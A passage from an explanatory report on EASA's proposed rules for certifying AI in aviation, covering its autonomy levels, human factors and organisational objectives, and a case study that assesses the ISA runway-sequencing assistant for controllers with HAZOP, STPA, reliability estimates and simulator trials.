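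EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, open for comment for three months. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The group that helped to develop the proposal included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026), an article by the aviation training publisher Halldale. Companies that may have to meet the specifications therefore helped to write them. As with delegation, the argument for involving them is that they know the technology best, and the objection is that they have an interest in the outcome.

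The specifications would have little force by themselves. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, airlines and air traffic services. When EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed the first notice but no second one.

The agency also released a Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue would still be guidance in its final form. It extends the paper's coverage to advanced automation and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

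### From assistance to automation

EASA classifies an AI system by how much authority it has. The examples in the table are hypothetical and all concern a tool that helps air traffic controllers put aircraft in order for landing.

| Level | Division of work | What the landing tool might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No direct user and no link to a decision | Clean up radar data in the background |
| 1A | The system helps a person perceive the situation | Highlight an aircraft that is flying unusually fast |
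| 1B | The system helps a person choose, and the person decides and acts | Suggest a landing order |
| 2A | The system carries out agreed tasks under a person's full oversight | Send routine speed instructions, which the controller can veto |
| 2B | The system and the person pursue a shared goal and can divide the tasks anew as they go | Argue for a different order and take over some instructions when the controller is busy |
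| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | Run the landing sequence while a distant supervisor stands by |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision | Run the sequence alone |

EASA assigns the assurance level separately from the AI level because the AI level measures a system's authority rather than its danger. Even a Level 1A display can be critical to safety if a controller relies on it to keep aircraft apart.

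The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on who carries out the action. A controller who accepts 200 suggestions a day without studying them is still using a Level 1B system, because the controller formally makes each decision. The classification is based on the intended division of work, so it cannot show how much people depend on the system in practice.

At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions by itself, but EASA holds that the user remains accountable for the operation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. The ECA is objecting to Level 2 itself, so better guidance on Level 2 would not resolve its objection.

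EASA would argue in its defence that the user can override the system at any time. How well this protects people depends on whether a busy user notices that an override is needed, which is a question for human factors research. The dispute may not become urgent soon. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, though EASA itself gives no such date in the article.

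### The four building blocks

EASA sorts its objectives into four "building blocks". The first is the trustworthiness analysis, which every applicant must complete in full. The applicant identifies the users, their tasks and the conditions of use, and then assesses safety, security and ethics. Objective CO-01 requires a list of the intended users with any assumptions about their training, qualifications and skills. This requirement matters because such assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files in the MAX programme.

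The second block, AI assurance, addresses the lack of a link between requirements and code. Its main part is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to the learning process. Besides training and testing the model, developers must set data quality requirements and check the data against both these requirements and the operational design domain. They must also verify the version that will run in service, because compressing a model to fit an aircraft's computer can change its behaviour. The block also covers data recording and explanations for engineers and investigators.

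The third block, human factors for AI, includes the explanations that users receive while they work. The fourth, safety risk mitigation, exists because engineers may never understand a model well enough to meet every objective. In that case, a monitor might check the model's output, disable the model if the output goes out of bounds, and switch to a conventional backup.

Such a backup may make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but EASA does not let it do so for the trustworthiness analysis. A company that adds a monitor must therefore still find out who will use its system.

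### Where AI is not yet allowed

EASA will initially refuse AI components that need either of the two highest software assurance levels for aircraft, A and B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. The highest level allowed is C, for "major" failures, if the component is trained on labelled examples, and D, for "minor" failures, if it learns from unlabelled data. Similar limits apply in air traffic control. Engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level because an independent one backs it up, but for now EASA will not allow this for the parts inside an AI component.

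The agency gives two reasons. Operational experience is scarce, and for several of the hardest objectives nobody has yet established how an applicant could show compliance at the highest levels. The test arithmetic from the first section points the same way. If one independent test image stood for one flight hour, a developer would need about

- 300,000 images without an error to support the ceiling for a major failure,
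- 30 million for a hazardous one, and
- 3 billion for a catastrophic one.

A well-funded company could collect the first set. The comparison is rough because authorities do not approve software by failure rate, but it suggests that the limit is near the point where testing becomes impractical.

However, this exclusion depends on classifying functions correctly, and the classification may rest on an assumption about people. EASA's limit would still allow an AI function that a manufacturer classed as "major" by the reasoning Boeing applied to MCAS. The limit keeps AI out of functions that engineers know to be critical, but not out of those they class as less critical because they overestimate the user.

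### Rules for cockpits and the gap in control rooms

EASA's human factors guidance builds on CS 25.1302, the flight-deck design rule in its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. Boeing did not assess MCAS against this rule. Paragraphs (a) to (c) aim to prevent errors by making the flight deck easier to use. Because crews will still make mistakes, paragraph (d) requires equipment that lets them manage those mistakes "to the extent practicable". For example, a pilot who enters the wrong waypoint should be able to see the wrong route on a display and correct it before the aircraft turns.

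Paragraph (d) covers errors reasonably expected from a crew acting in good faith, but not errors of skill in flying by hand. EASA treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict in its guidance on the rule, much as the FAA does, so applicants show compliance by following design principles and evaluating the cockpit with pilots.

EASA considers 25.1302 a valid starting point for Level 1 systems. It wants more for Level 2, partly because users' errors will change. A user who constantly acknowledges and approves a machine's actions has more chances to press the wrong button, and EASA notes that 25.1302 does not cover such slips. EASA also expects users to accept wrong but plausible outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and 2B.

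Air traffic control has no equivalent of 25.1302. According to EASA, the EU regulation on air traffic services does not require human factors to be considered when designing equipment or introducing new technology. The regulation does cover controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters. It also requires a safety assessment when a provider changes its equipment, procedures or staff roles, but the assessment need not cover human factors. EASA instead refers applicants to voluntary methods, including one from SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme.

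The rules for control rooms cover controller fatigue but not whether a new screen is confusing. This matters for AI because EASA says companies are already exploring AI assistance for controllers. A manufacturer of such an assistant would have only guidance to start from, while a manufacturer of a cockpit assistant has a binding rule to build on.

### Designing for a human and a machine

Issue 2 has 34 numbered human factors objectives. They start from an agreed division of tasks between user and system, which the applicant must document in the concept of operations. In *cooperation*, at Level 2A, that division is fixed in advance and the system works towards the user's goal. In *collaboration*, at Level 2B, user and system must share an understanding of the situation and can change the division as they work.

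Objective HF-05 sets an ambitious goal for collaboration. Because people under stress can become fixed on one plan, the system should recognise when the user's strategy in a complex situation is not the best available, propose another and give its reasons. It must also accept a refusal. A controller trying to bring ten aircraft in around a thunderstorm might well benefit from such advice. But the system's assessment of the controller's plan comes from the same kind of model whose reliability is in doubt, and the controller must judge it when time is shortest. Being able to refuse the advice helps only if the controller can still tell whether it is good.

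The proposed rules also cover communication between the user and the system in detail. A system that takes spoken instructions should detect when it is misunderstanding them and offer another means of input, such as a keyboard. EASA considers a mute button insufficient because the information still has to reach the user. A system that takes commands by gesture has to ignore movements that people make while talking.

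Three objectives on errors show what a company would actually have to do.

Under HF-26, the applicant should minimise user errors that the design causes. As a means of compliance, EASA anticipates a design team with at least a data scientist, an expert in the field, an ethicist and a user experience designer. The team should find out what users need, keep the interface simple and its terms consistent, analyse likely errors, and test the system with as broad a range of users as possible. For example, if a trial of a landing-order tool showed that controllers read the list from bottom to top, the team might redesign the list.

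HF-27 is about errors in teamwork. Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which means using all the available people, equipment and procedures well, and EASA wants an equivalent for people and AI. The applicant must make clear which tasks belong to the user and which to the system. Otherwise each controller may believe the tool has sent an instruction that nobody has sent. If AI replaces one of two people who check each other's work, the new procedure must be at least as effective as the old one. User trials should show that the system's representation of the situation matches the user's understanding of it.

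That standard is demanding in principle, but parts of the guidance lack detail. For disputes over who has authority to decide, EASA notes only that a Level 2B system will be able to argue for the outcome it prefers, and offers no way to show that the right party will prevail.

Under HF-28, a system should tolerate users' errors. It should check that an input has the expected format, such as numbers where it needs numbers, and show what was wrong before prompting for the entry again. It should also log errors so that designers can find patterns in them. These measures suit typing mistakes, but a format check will not catch a controller accepting a bad landing order, because the entry is valid. EASA expects this kind of error to become more common.

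Other objectives cover that case better. HF-04 requires the system to request a cross-check when a procedure calls for one, and EASA wants systems to measure and show how confident they are in their outputs. These protections depend on a system being less confident when it is wrong. But a neural network can be confident and wrong, particularly on inputs unlike its training data, so EASA also wants monitoring for conditions outside the operational design domain.

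Objectives HF-31 to HF-34 cover failures of the system itself. The system should diagnose the failure, explain it, propose a solution and help to carry it out. The MAX crews, who faced contradictory displays and shaking control columns, would have found this help useful. But a system can hardly diagnose a fault in a sensor it relies on without independent information, so the diagnosis objective indirectly requires another sensor or a separate monitor.

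In its means of compliance for HF-26 to HF-28, EASA does not state how many users an applicant should test, whether a fault should surprise them, or how many may fail. Boeing could therefore have described its simulator sessions as user testing. EASA calls these means "anticipated", so it may yet add such details. The most useful addition would be to require the test that Boeing left out, with unprepared users and all the misleading cues of a real fault.

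### Eight provisions for organisations

Issue 2 has about 35 pages on human factors, nearly 40 on learning assurance and five on organisations. EASA sets out eight provisions for organisations and suggests means of compliance for five of them.

| Provision | What the organisation should do | Detail EASA adds |
|---|---|---|
| ORG-01 | Review its processes and adapt them to AI | None, apart from an example for design companies |
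| ORG-02 | Keep assessing security risks in design, production and operation | Threats such as poisoned data and inputs designed to overload a model |
| ORG-03 | Keep assessing safety from operational data and events | Choose safety measures, look for trends and fix problems |
| ORG-04 | Keep assessing ethical aspects | Set up an ethics review board and a monitoring process |
| ORG-05 | Adapt its risk management to AI | Let suppliers, users and workers report weaknesses, risks or bias |
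| ORG-06 | Make safety-related AI systems open to internal and external audit | None |
| ORG-07 | Adapt its training | Identify the skills people need and change the syllabus |
| ORG-08 | Ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of AI | None |

In practice, ORG-01 may require a design company to get EASA's approval for a significant change to its internal assurance system before it applies to certify an AI product. EASA expects AI to affect almost all of the company's processes, from record-keeping to the supervision of suppliers. ORG-02 prepares companies for EU information security rules that began to apply in 2025 and 2026.

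ORG-04 and ORG-05 create channels for reporting concerns, which a mechanic could use after noticing that an inspection tool misses cracks in one alloy, but they add no protection for people who report. ORG-06 covers audits of the AI system. An auditor could examine the system's data and test records without learning that the team had skipped a review to meet a deadline.

EASA wants awareness training for all staff, including top management, and thinks instructors, examiners and inspectors need it too. ORG-08 makes the operator responsible for addressing the problem that an existing licence may not test a person's ability to supervise a machine. This is odd, because authorities issue pilots' licences and an airline cannot change what those licences test.

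ORG-03 is the most valuable of the eight because it could reveal that an assumption about users has failed. Under other objectives that support it, the manufacturer writes down its assumptions about users, sets thresholds for checking whether its design assumptions still hold, and provides the means to record how people use the system. Both the manufacturer and the organisation using the system then monitor the data.

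Suppose a manufacturer assumes controllers will wrongly accept one bad suggestion in 100. Its tool makes 500 suggestions a day at a busy centre, and one in 1,000 is bad, which gives about 45 bad suggestions in three months. If the assumption is right, controllers should accept none or perhaps one. If they actually accept one in ten, reviewers should find four or five, enough to prompt an investigation. Three months of service could therefore reveal a wrong assumption that a small trial before approval might miss, provided that somebody can identify the bad suggestions afterwards. The drawback is that passengers are exposed to the risk in the meantime. EASA also leaves open who must restrict the tool's use when the numbers cross a threshold.

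The eight provisions do not mention production pressure, staffing levels or safety culture, and they do not require engineers who judge safety to be independent of managers who care about delivery dates. The pressure on Boeing's FAA representatives and the FAA's shortage of staff to supervise them probably would not have breached any of the provisions.

This brevity is defensible. Issue 2 describes what AI changes, and deadlines and understaffing long predate AI. European rules already require approved organisations to manage safety, and EASA expects the user organisation's SMS to include monitoring of AI in service. EASA also lists the SMS among the design-company processes that AI affects. Repeating those rules in an AI document would add pages and perhaps contradictions.

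The defence works better for general hazards, such as tired staff, than for pressures specific to AI. A company may want to retrain a model quickly after a poor month, buy one from a supplier that will not disclose its data, or cut the staff whose work the model has taken over. An SMS can address all of these if someone enters them as hazards. A safety manager who understands maintenance errors may not think to do so, and a short list of examples in ORG-05 would help. Boeing's experience also suggests that the formal system may not reflect what employees see.

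### What the newer proposals change

EASA's public descriptions of the newer texts suggest much the same balance. The September 2026 paper groups the framework under four themes, none of which is organisations: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight with human factors, and ethics. EASA told Halldale that the first notice would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, which resembles ORG-03. The proposal also covers expertise in companies and authorities, keeps the initial limit on criticality, and bars safety-related systems from learning while in service.

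EASA has strengthened some of its emphasis on users. It now states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors. This change is sensible because the original objective demanded "no risk" of over-reliance, which no applicant could prove, whereas human factors specialists can measure how often users accept a wrong answer.

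Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3 systems whose users are remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, describes two substitutes for a person on the spot: a remote supervisor who steps in when the system raises an alert, and an independent technical system that imitates a watchful human. The remote supervisor faces a worse form of the MAX pilots' problem, because they must understand an unexpected fault from a distance after hours without incident.

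The post also reports a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because certification has traditionally counted the harm a system may do when it fails but not the accidents it prevents, and a strict rule can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit. But the benefit of a warning system depends on how pilots respond to it, and a manufacturer that estimates their responses optimistically would now get less scrutiny as well as a milder failure classification.

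The pilots' associations have focused on authority, training and data. During the consultation, ECA and IFALPA (the international federation of airline pilots' associations) issued *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which calls for transparent systems and for training that preserves core flying skills. ECA also told Halldale that it wants AI brought fully into safety management systems and opposes the use of pilots' data for punishment or profit. This last demand affects ORG-03 and HF-28, which both depend on detailed records of what users do wrong. Pilots who expect their airline to use those records against them have a reason to resist the recording or work around it.

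### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but creates no requirements for applicants. One principle is to distinguish AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, as EASA also does. Another is to avoid treating AI as a person. EASA partly shares this concern and uses the term "situation representation" to avoid attributing human awareness to a system, but it also expects AI systems to become "teammates".

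The larger difference is that the American roadmap concentrates on safety assurance and has nothing comparable to EASA's 34 human factors objectives or its compulsory ethics assessment. A narrow document is easier to finish and leaves cockpit design to the specialists and rules that already deal with it. But it has the same weakness that the MAX exposed, where the people who analysed the software and the people who understood pilots did not see the same information.

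Companies will also need an agreed engineering method. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been jointly developing one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA's 2024 paper described the work as in progress, and Waller's slides list the joint working group among the agency's partners during the 2025 consultation. The standard is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. Such a standard can require evidence that a model detects the runway, but human factors work is still needed to provide evidence about the pilot who relies on it.

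## Testing an AI assistant for air traffic controllers with human factors methods

EASA wants companies to test AI tools with the people who will use them, but has not yet specified how. Researchers have tried several human factors methods on one prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off.

### What the assistant does

ISA is a tool for tower controllers at airports with a single runway. Its developers built it for Alicante airport in Spain as part of HAIKU, an EU-funded research project on AI in aviation, but the airport has not put it into service. The trials included periods with 40 arrivals and departures an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

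In ISA, as Stroeve and colleagues describe it, a machine learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands. A conventional optimisation program combines these predictions with taxi times, departure slots and aircraft types to calculate an order for the aircraft. Only the prediction is learned from data, but the rest of the calculation depends on it. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft that will land 20 seconds earlier than predicted is about 1.4 kilometres closer than the program assumes.

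If an arriving aircraft is flying too fast, ISA may move it ahead of a departure waiting beside the runway. The new position blinks on the controller's display, with a short reason. The controller accepts the change by clearing the aircraft in the new order, and rejects it by clearing them in the old one, after which ISA recalculates. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the blinking stops and the new order stays on the screen.

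This design saves clicks in a busy tower, but it makes inattention look like agreement. In one of Stroeve and colleagues' scenarios, something near the runway distracts the controller while ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival. The controller looks back, sees the new order, and clears the departure after a delay. By then the arriving aircraft is so close that its pilots have to break off the landing. The system's log would show a controller following ISA's suggestion, so monitoring users, as EASA proposes, would require some other way to find out whether the controller had judged it.

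### How ready is it?

Engineers often grade new technology on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, has published a matching human readiness scale, which measures how ready a technology is for its intended users in its intended setting. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, levels 4 to 6 cover prototypes and simulations, and levels 7 to 9 cover full-scale tests, approval and monitored service.

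ISA has completed level 5 on both scales. It has also been tested in a realistic simulator, the kind of test level 6 requires, but the controllers asked for so many changes that Stroeve and colleagues do not count level 6 as reached.

A certifier can compare a system's technology and human readiness levels to spot a mismatch. A system at technology level 8 and human level 4 works technically, but nobody has shown that ordinary users can cope with it. The 737 MAX software was arguably an example, in that nobody had shown ordinary pilots could cope with it when a sensor failed. However, a human readiness level indicates only what kind of test a project has completed, not how many people took part or whether anything went wrong that they could have noticed.

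### Looking for hazards on paper

Most of the methods begin with task analysis, which breaks work into steps and records who does what, when, and with what information. For ISA, the team drew an operations sequence diagram, a timeline of events with separate entries at each time step for the real situation, what the controller probably believes and what the system has calculated. At the start of the speeding-aircraft example, the data already show that a new order is needed, but the controller does not know it. Ten seconds later, the display is blinking and the controller is waiting for the result.

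The diagram took four people two days. A certifier can use it to check that the company has considered every point where the controller needs information, and that later tests cover the same steps. But it describes the work as designers and controllers expect it to happen, so it will not include shortcuts that controllers invent after a year with the tool.

The team used the diagram in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured group discussion that originated in the chemical industry. Participants apply guide words such as "not done", "too late" or "other than" to each step to find ways it could go wrong. Six people spent a day in Madrid applying the method to ISA. They included a tower supervisor who led the product's development and three controllers who had already used it in a simulator.

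"Not done" led them to consider the case where ISA fails to detect the speeding aircraft. They did not regard this as a safety problem because the controller would reorder the aircraft unaided, though a controller who had come to rely on the tool might respond a little late. "Other than" led them to consider a false alarm, which worried them more because it could put the aircraft in a dangerous order. They recommended training controllers to spot false alarms, and inserting some into training or a later trial to see whether controllers noticed. The discussion also led to a limit of three aircraft on each reordering, so that one change would not set off a cascade.

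A HAZOP gives a certifier a list of hazards, causes and safeguards, and the certifier can ask what happened to each recommendation. But the results depend on who attends. No data scientists took part in this one, so the group considered what ISA might display but not how its data or predictions might go wrong. The judgement that a missed warning is harmless also assumes controllers will keep their present skills. The participants left more confident in ISA because they felt they could compensate for its failures, but nobody had yet tested whether they could.

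Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from control instead of from steps. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. Stroeve and colleagues mention STPA only as a possible addition to their methods, but it is easy to see how it would apply to ISA. The most important control action is the controller's clearance to take off, and it could be unsafe in several ways:

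- The controller does not give it, and an aircraft stays on the runway in front of an arrival.
- The controller gives it when the gap is too small, because ISA has predicted the landing too late.
- The controller gives it after a delay, when a gap that was adequate has closed.

A fourth standard question is whether an action stops too soon or continues too long. This applies better to ISA's display than to a spoken clearance. A proposed order might remain on the screen after the gap it depends on has gone. An analyst could write a requirement that ISA withdraw a proposal once it expires, which a certifier could then test.

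The control diagram can also include managers and regulators. If managers respond to a lower workload by scheduling more flights, they remove the spare time in which a controller could have caught a mistake. A study of the screen alone would probably miss this organisational hazard. However, STPA can produce hundreds of scenarios without showing which are likely.

Both methods also depend on some idea of how the AI and its users will fail. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, considers the lack of this knowledge the main gap in current hazard analysis. Specialists know about general faults such as biased data, but cannot yet predict when a particular kind of model will show them. They know even less about when people will stop checking the output of a particular design. Kirwan asks how anyone can certify a safety-critical system if its AI can fail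 and its users are likely to become complacent, and suggests months-long simulations.

### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis is used to estimate the missing probabilities. An analyst gives each step in the task analysis a basic probability of error and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or a poor display. The analyst then allows for the chance that somebody catches the mistake.

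Suppose that ISA proposes an order with too small a gap. The analyst might assume that a controller misses such an error once in 100 times, and triple this for time pressure. If the arriving pilots fail to break off their landing once in 100 times, the chance that a bad proposal leads to serious danger is

0.01 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.0003,

or three in 10,000. But the controllers may have seen ISA give good advice for two years. If that makes them ten times as likely to miss the error, the result rises to three in 1,000. Nobody has data for this factor, because no controller has used ISA for two years.

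These numbers are invented. A real analysis would have better sources for some of them, but the problem with the last factor would remain, which helps explain why the FAA will not quantify crew error. A certifier can still use the analysis to see what the safety argument depends on. In this example, the pilots' ability to break off the landing reduces the danger a hundredfold, so anything that weakens that ability, such as fog, deserves close attention.

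A more elaborate alternative is to model the aircraft, pilots and controllers on a computer and run the model thousands of times with different reaction times and errors. Stroeve and colleagues recommend this as a next step for ISA, to estimate how often aircraft would enter the runway when they should not. The model handles timing better than a string of multiplications, but it still needs realistic data from people on how they react to wrong advice.

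### Eight controllers in a simulator

In spring 2025, eight licensed tower controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience tried ISA, one at a time, in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. After training on the tool, each controller worked a long session that included heavy traffic. They could choose whether to use ISA during the session, and were interviewed afterwards.

The controllers liked ISA mainly as an extra safety net that drew attention to possible conflicts. They found its explanations clear but wanted some of them earlier (see the next section). They also asked for less delay in recalculation, changes that were easier to see and a clearer meaning for the exclamation mark that appears beside an aircraft. They thought ISA did little for efficiency, although it was designed to make better use of the runway. Some thought it was too cautious, and it could not adapt to the way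 each controller worked.

Of these methods, simulation gives a certifier the most direct evidence, because real users work with the system in conditions that resemble real ones. It also takes by far the most effort. Stroeve and colleagues put it at 90 days and eight people, compared with one day and six or seven people for a HAZOP. Nuclear regulators have made simulator trials of control rooms part of licensing, as a later section describes.

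The ISA trial had two weaknesses as safety evidence. The landing predictor was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, so testing it in a simulator could not show how it would perform in real winds or with an unusual military aircraft. The researchers also never deliberately made ISA give wrong advice, although this had been proposed in the HAZOP before the trial. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether controllers detect ISA's errors.

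In a simulator, researchers can measure controllers' mental workload and situation awareness as well as collect their opinions. Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person compared with what that person can handle. Specialists usually measure it with rating scales, sometimes supported by heart rate or performance on a second task. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In a well-known test, the researcher freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions such as which aircraft will land next.

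These measures would help a certifier compare the tower with and without ISA. If controllers using it felt less busy but could no longer say which aircraft was catching up with another, ISA would have reduced their awareness as well as their workload. Stroeve and colleagues mention that simulations showed a workload benefit, but for the eight sessions they report what the controllers said and give no workload or awareness scores. Kirwan expects AI to bring quiet periods followed by sudden bursts of work, especially when the AI stops functioning. An average score or a single rating at the end of a session may hide those bursts.

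### What 200 trials without an error can prove

Imagine a larger study in which controllers handle 200 of ISA's proposals without a dangerous error. By the rule already applied to test images and to pilots' recoveries, this supports, with 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that the error rate is below about

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5 per cent.

At that rate, a run of 200 clean trials would occur only about 5 per cent of the time. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the researchers would need about 300,000 trials without an error. If ISA made ten proposals an hour and the simulator ran for 2,000 hours a year, that would take 15 years.

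Even the 1.5 per cent is too favourable if the 200 trials come from eight people. Some controllers may have a habit that leads to the error, such as trusting the display when the radio is busy, while others never make the error. Repeating the test with the same eight people reveals little about how common the habit is. Even if none of the eight has the habit, up to 31 per cent of all controllers might.

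Specialists can reasonably reply that they use simulation to find design faults, not to measure rare events. A symbol that would mislead one controller in four has a 90 per cent chance of misleading at least one of eight. Controllers found ISA's exclamation mark unclear, and a designer can fix that without knowing how often it would have caused an accident. For a fault that affects one controller in ten, the chance drops to 57 per cent, so eight controllers are enough to find the obvious problems but rather few for finding less obvious ones.

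An authority should accept the reply that a simulation is a search for faults, and require the company to show that it looked where faults were likely. The eight sessions could reveal faults in the display, but they were a poor way to find over-reliance because ISA was never deliberately made to give wrong output.

Using deliberate errors would also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers replay 3,000 recorded traffic situations, without any controllers, and ISA never proposes a dangerous order. This supports a rate of dangerous proposals below one in 1,000. If controllers then catch all of 300 deliberately wrong proposals, they probably miss fewer than one in 100. Together these results support a rate of about one in 100,000 for dangerous proposals that controllers miss, from 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. However, as with the MAX crews, controllers would be less surprised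 by each further error, so the 300 errors would need nearly 300 controllers. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to notice as the ones ISA makes.

### Combining the evidence

Stroeve and colleagues used ISA to illustrate a method for combining such results that they had developed in HUCAN, another European project. The project argues that developers should consider certification from the start. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues warn that applying the rules late can force an expensive redesign or end a project, and that there is not yet a standard method for matching certification objectives to the stages of AI development.

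The assessment runs in a cycle of seven steps, which the team repeats as the design matures:

1. Agree on the objectives, the scope and what counts as acceptable. For ISA, the standard was comparison with current operations.
2. Describe the whole sociotechnical system, including the assumptions behind it.
3. List the conditions that vary, such as a distracted controller, a shift handover, a blocked radio channel or a wind missing from the training data.
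4. Build critical scenarios from these conditions.
5. Assess how the system performs in the scenarios, using methods such as those above.
6. Evaluate the results together.
7. If they are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and return to step 5.

The team assesses performance in ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Resilience here means the ability to keep working through disturbances. Societal sustainability includes privacy, fairness and whether people's jobs remain meaningful. The team rates each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and gives an area more than one rating if there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

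ISA's assessment covered seven of the ten areas, leaving out security and the two kinds of sustainability. After the first prototype, there was too little evidence to rule out any rating for the five areas assessed at that stage. The results were clearer after the second prototype.

| Area | Possible ratings | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Tolerable or acceptable | Extra warning of conflicts, but controllers may miss ISA's errors |
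| Resilience | Tolerable or acceptable | Early detection of problems, but predictions learned from simulator data |
| Human factors | Tolerable or acceptable | Clear explanations, some of them late; possible over-reliance |
| Accountability | Tolerable or acceptable | A safety plan exists, but no method yet for monitoring the AI's risks |
| Responsibility | Any of the three | Clear reporting lines in the company, but undefined duties for developers |
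| Liability | Unacceptable or tolerable | The controller may be liable after following bad advice |
| Efficiency | Tolerable | Too cautious for some controllers, with no adjustment to their styles |

Stroeve and colleagues call these results illustrative. The safety rating is only illustrative because they excluded "unacceptable" although nobody had tested whether controllers would catch a wrong order, and they list failing to catch one as a risk. The controllers' good opinion of ISA as a safety net is relevant evidence, but only about the times when ISA is right.

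The evidence on the organisation was even more limited. It came from an interview in which a Human Factors and safety expert put 40 questions to one director of the air traffic company that co-developed ISA. The director had to imagine that two aircraft had nearly collided on the runway after ISA had been in use for some time, and that the news had reached social media. Asked whether the company had clearly laid out responsibilities and reporting lines for AI, the director answered "Yes", and this counted in ISA's favour. The company did not yet use AI in operations, so most of the answers described intentions. Stroeve and colleagues say that a real assessment would require documents such as risk assessments, minutes and job descriptions. The interview was still useful because it revealed topics that the company had not considered. The director worried most that controllers would lose their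 skills.

The liability rating reflects a dilemma for controllers. After an accident, a court might question a controller for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Aviation relies on "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes, because people who fear punishment stop reporting problems. If any other controller would probably have trusted ISA too, blaming the one on duty would be unfair. Stroeve and colleagues suggest holding mock trials to examine this question before a real accident happens.

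A design goes back if any area is clearly unacceptable, however good the others are. Areas that are only tolerable can pass if advantages elsewhere make up for them. The framework has no formula for deciding when they do, and leaves this to the team and the company's managers.

The ISA study's best example was a proposal to adjust the tool to each controller's style. This would improve efficiency, since bolder controllers could get bolder suggestions. But it might also make ISA less useful as a safety net, complicate training and teamwork, and expose both the controller and the company to blame if an accident followed the use of a bold setting. A team that looked only at efficiency would probably have approved the change. The assessment revealed these drawbacks but could not measure them.

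ISA's developers accepted all the recommended design changes, including an indicator of how certain ISA's output is, predictions trained on real traffic, and regular periods of work without the tool to preserve controllers' skills. The developers have to make such improvements before ISA can move on to tests in a working tower.

Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their framework. They have not compared it with other approaches, and it has few methods for security and liability. It also excludes systems that keep learning in service, and they have not studied generative AI such as chatbots. Independence is a further limit, because Kirwan, one of the three authors, wrote the human factors requirements against which the team checked ISA. An authority would want somebody without a stake in the methods or the product to repeat at least part of the work.

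### Questions a regulator does not ask

Kirwan's requirements come from the HAIKU project. There are 165 of them in eight areas, and 51 also appear in EASA's guidance. (Kirwan's counts for the separate areas add up to 167.)

| Area | Number | An example, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users take part in looking for hazards? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Can the person reject a task the AI assigns? |
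| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see which data the AI ignored? |
| Communication | 21 | Do users know the limits of the AI's language ability? |
| Teamwork | 11 | Are there enough skilled staff to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Have users seen examples of wrong advice in training? |
| Competence and training | 18 | Has the company dealt with the risk of lost skills? |
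| Organisational readiness | 25 | Will the number of staff change? |

The last area differs most from ordinary certification. Kirwan's January 2025 preprint of the same title gives more examples of questions in this area, including whether staff will be paid less, whether users think introducing the AI is a good idea, and whether they are comfortable with their legal position. Other questions are whether the AI will weaken the protection that just culture gives, or harm users' physical or mental wellbeing.

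Kirwan explains that HAIKU set out to help designers, so its scope is broader than a regulator's. Working practices, competence and wellbeing affect whether people accept a system, and indirectly how well it performs and whether they notice its errors. In the preprint, he adds that he wrote the requirements as questions because they are for design teams, not certification. Nobody yet knows the best answer to many of them, and a question encourages a team to look for its own.

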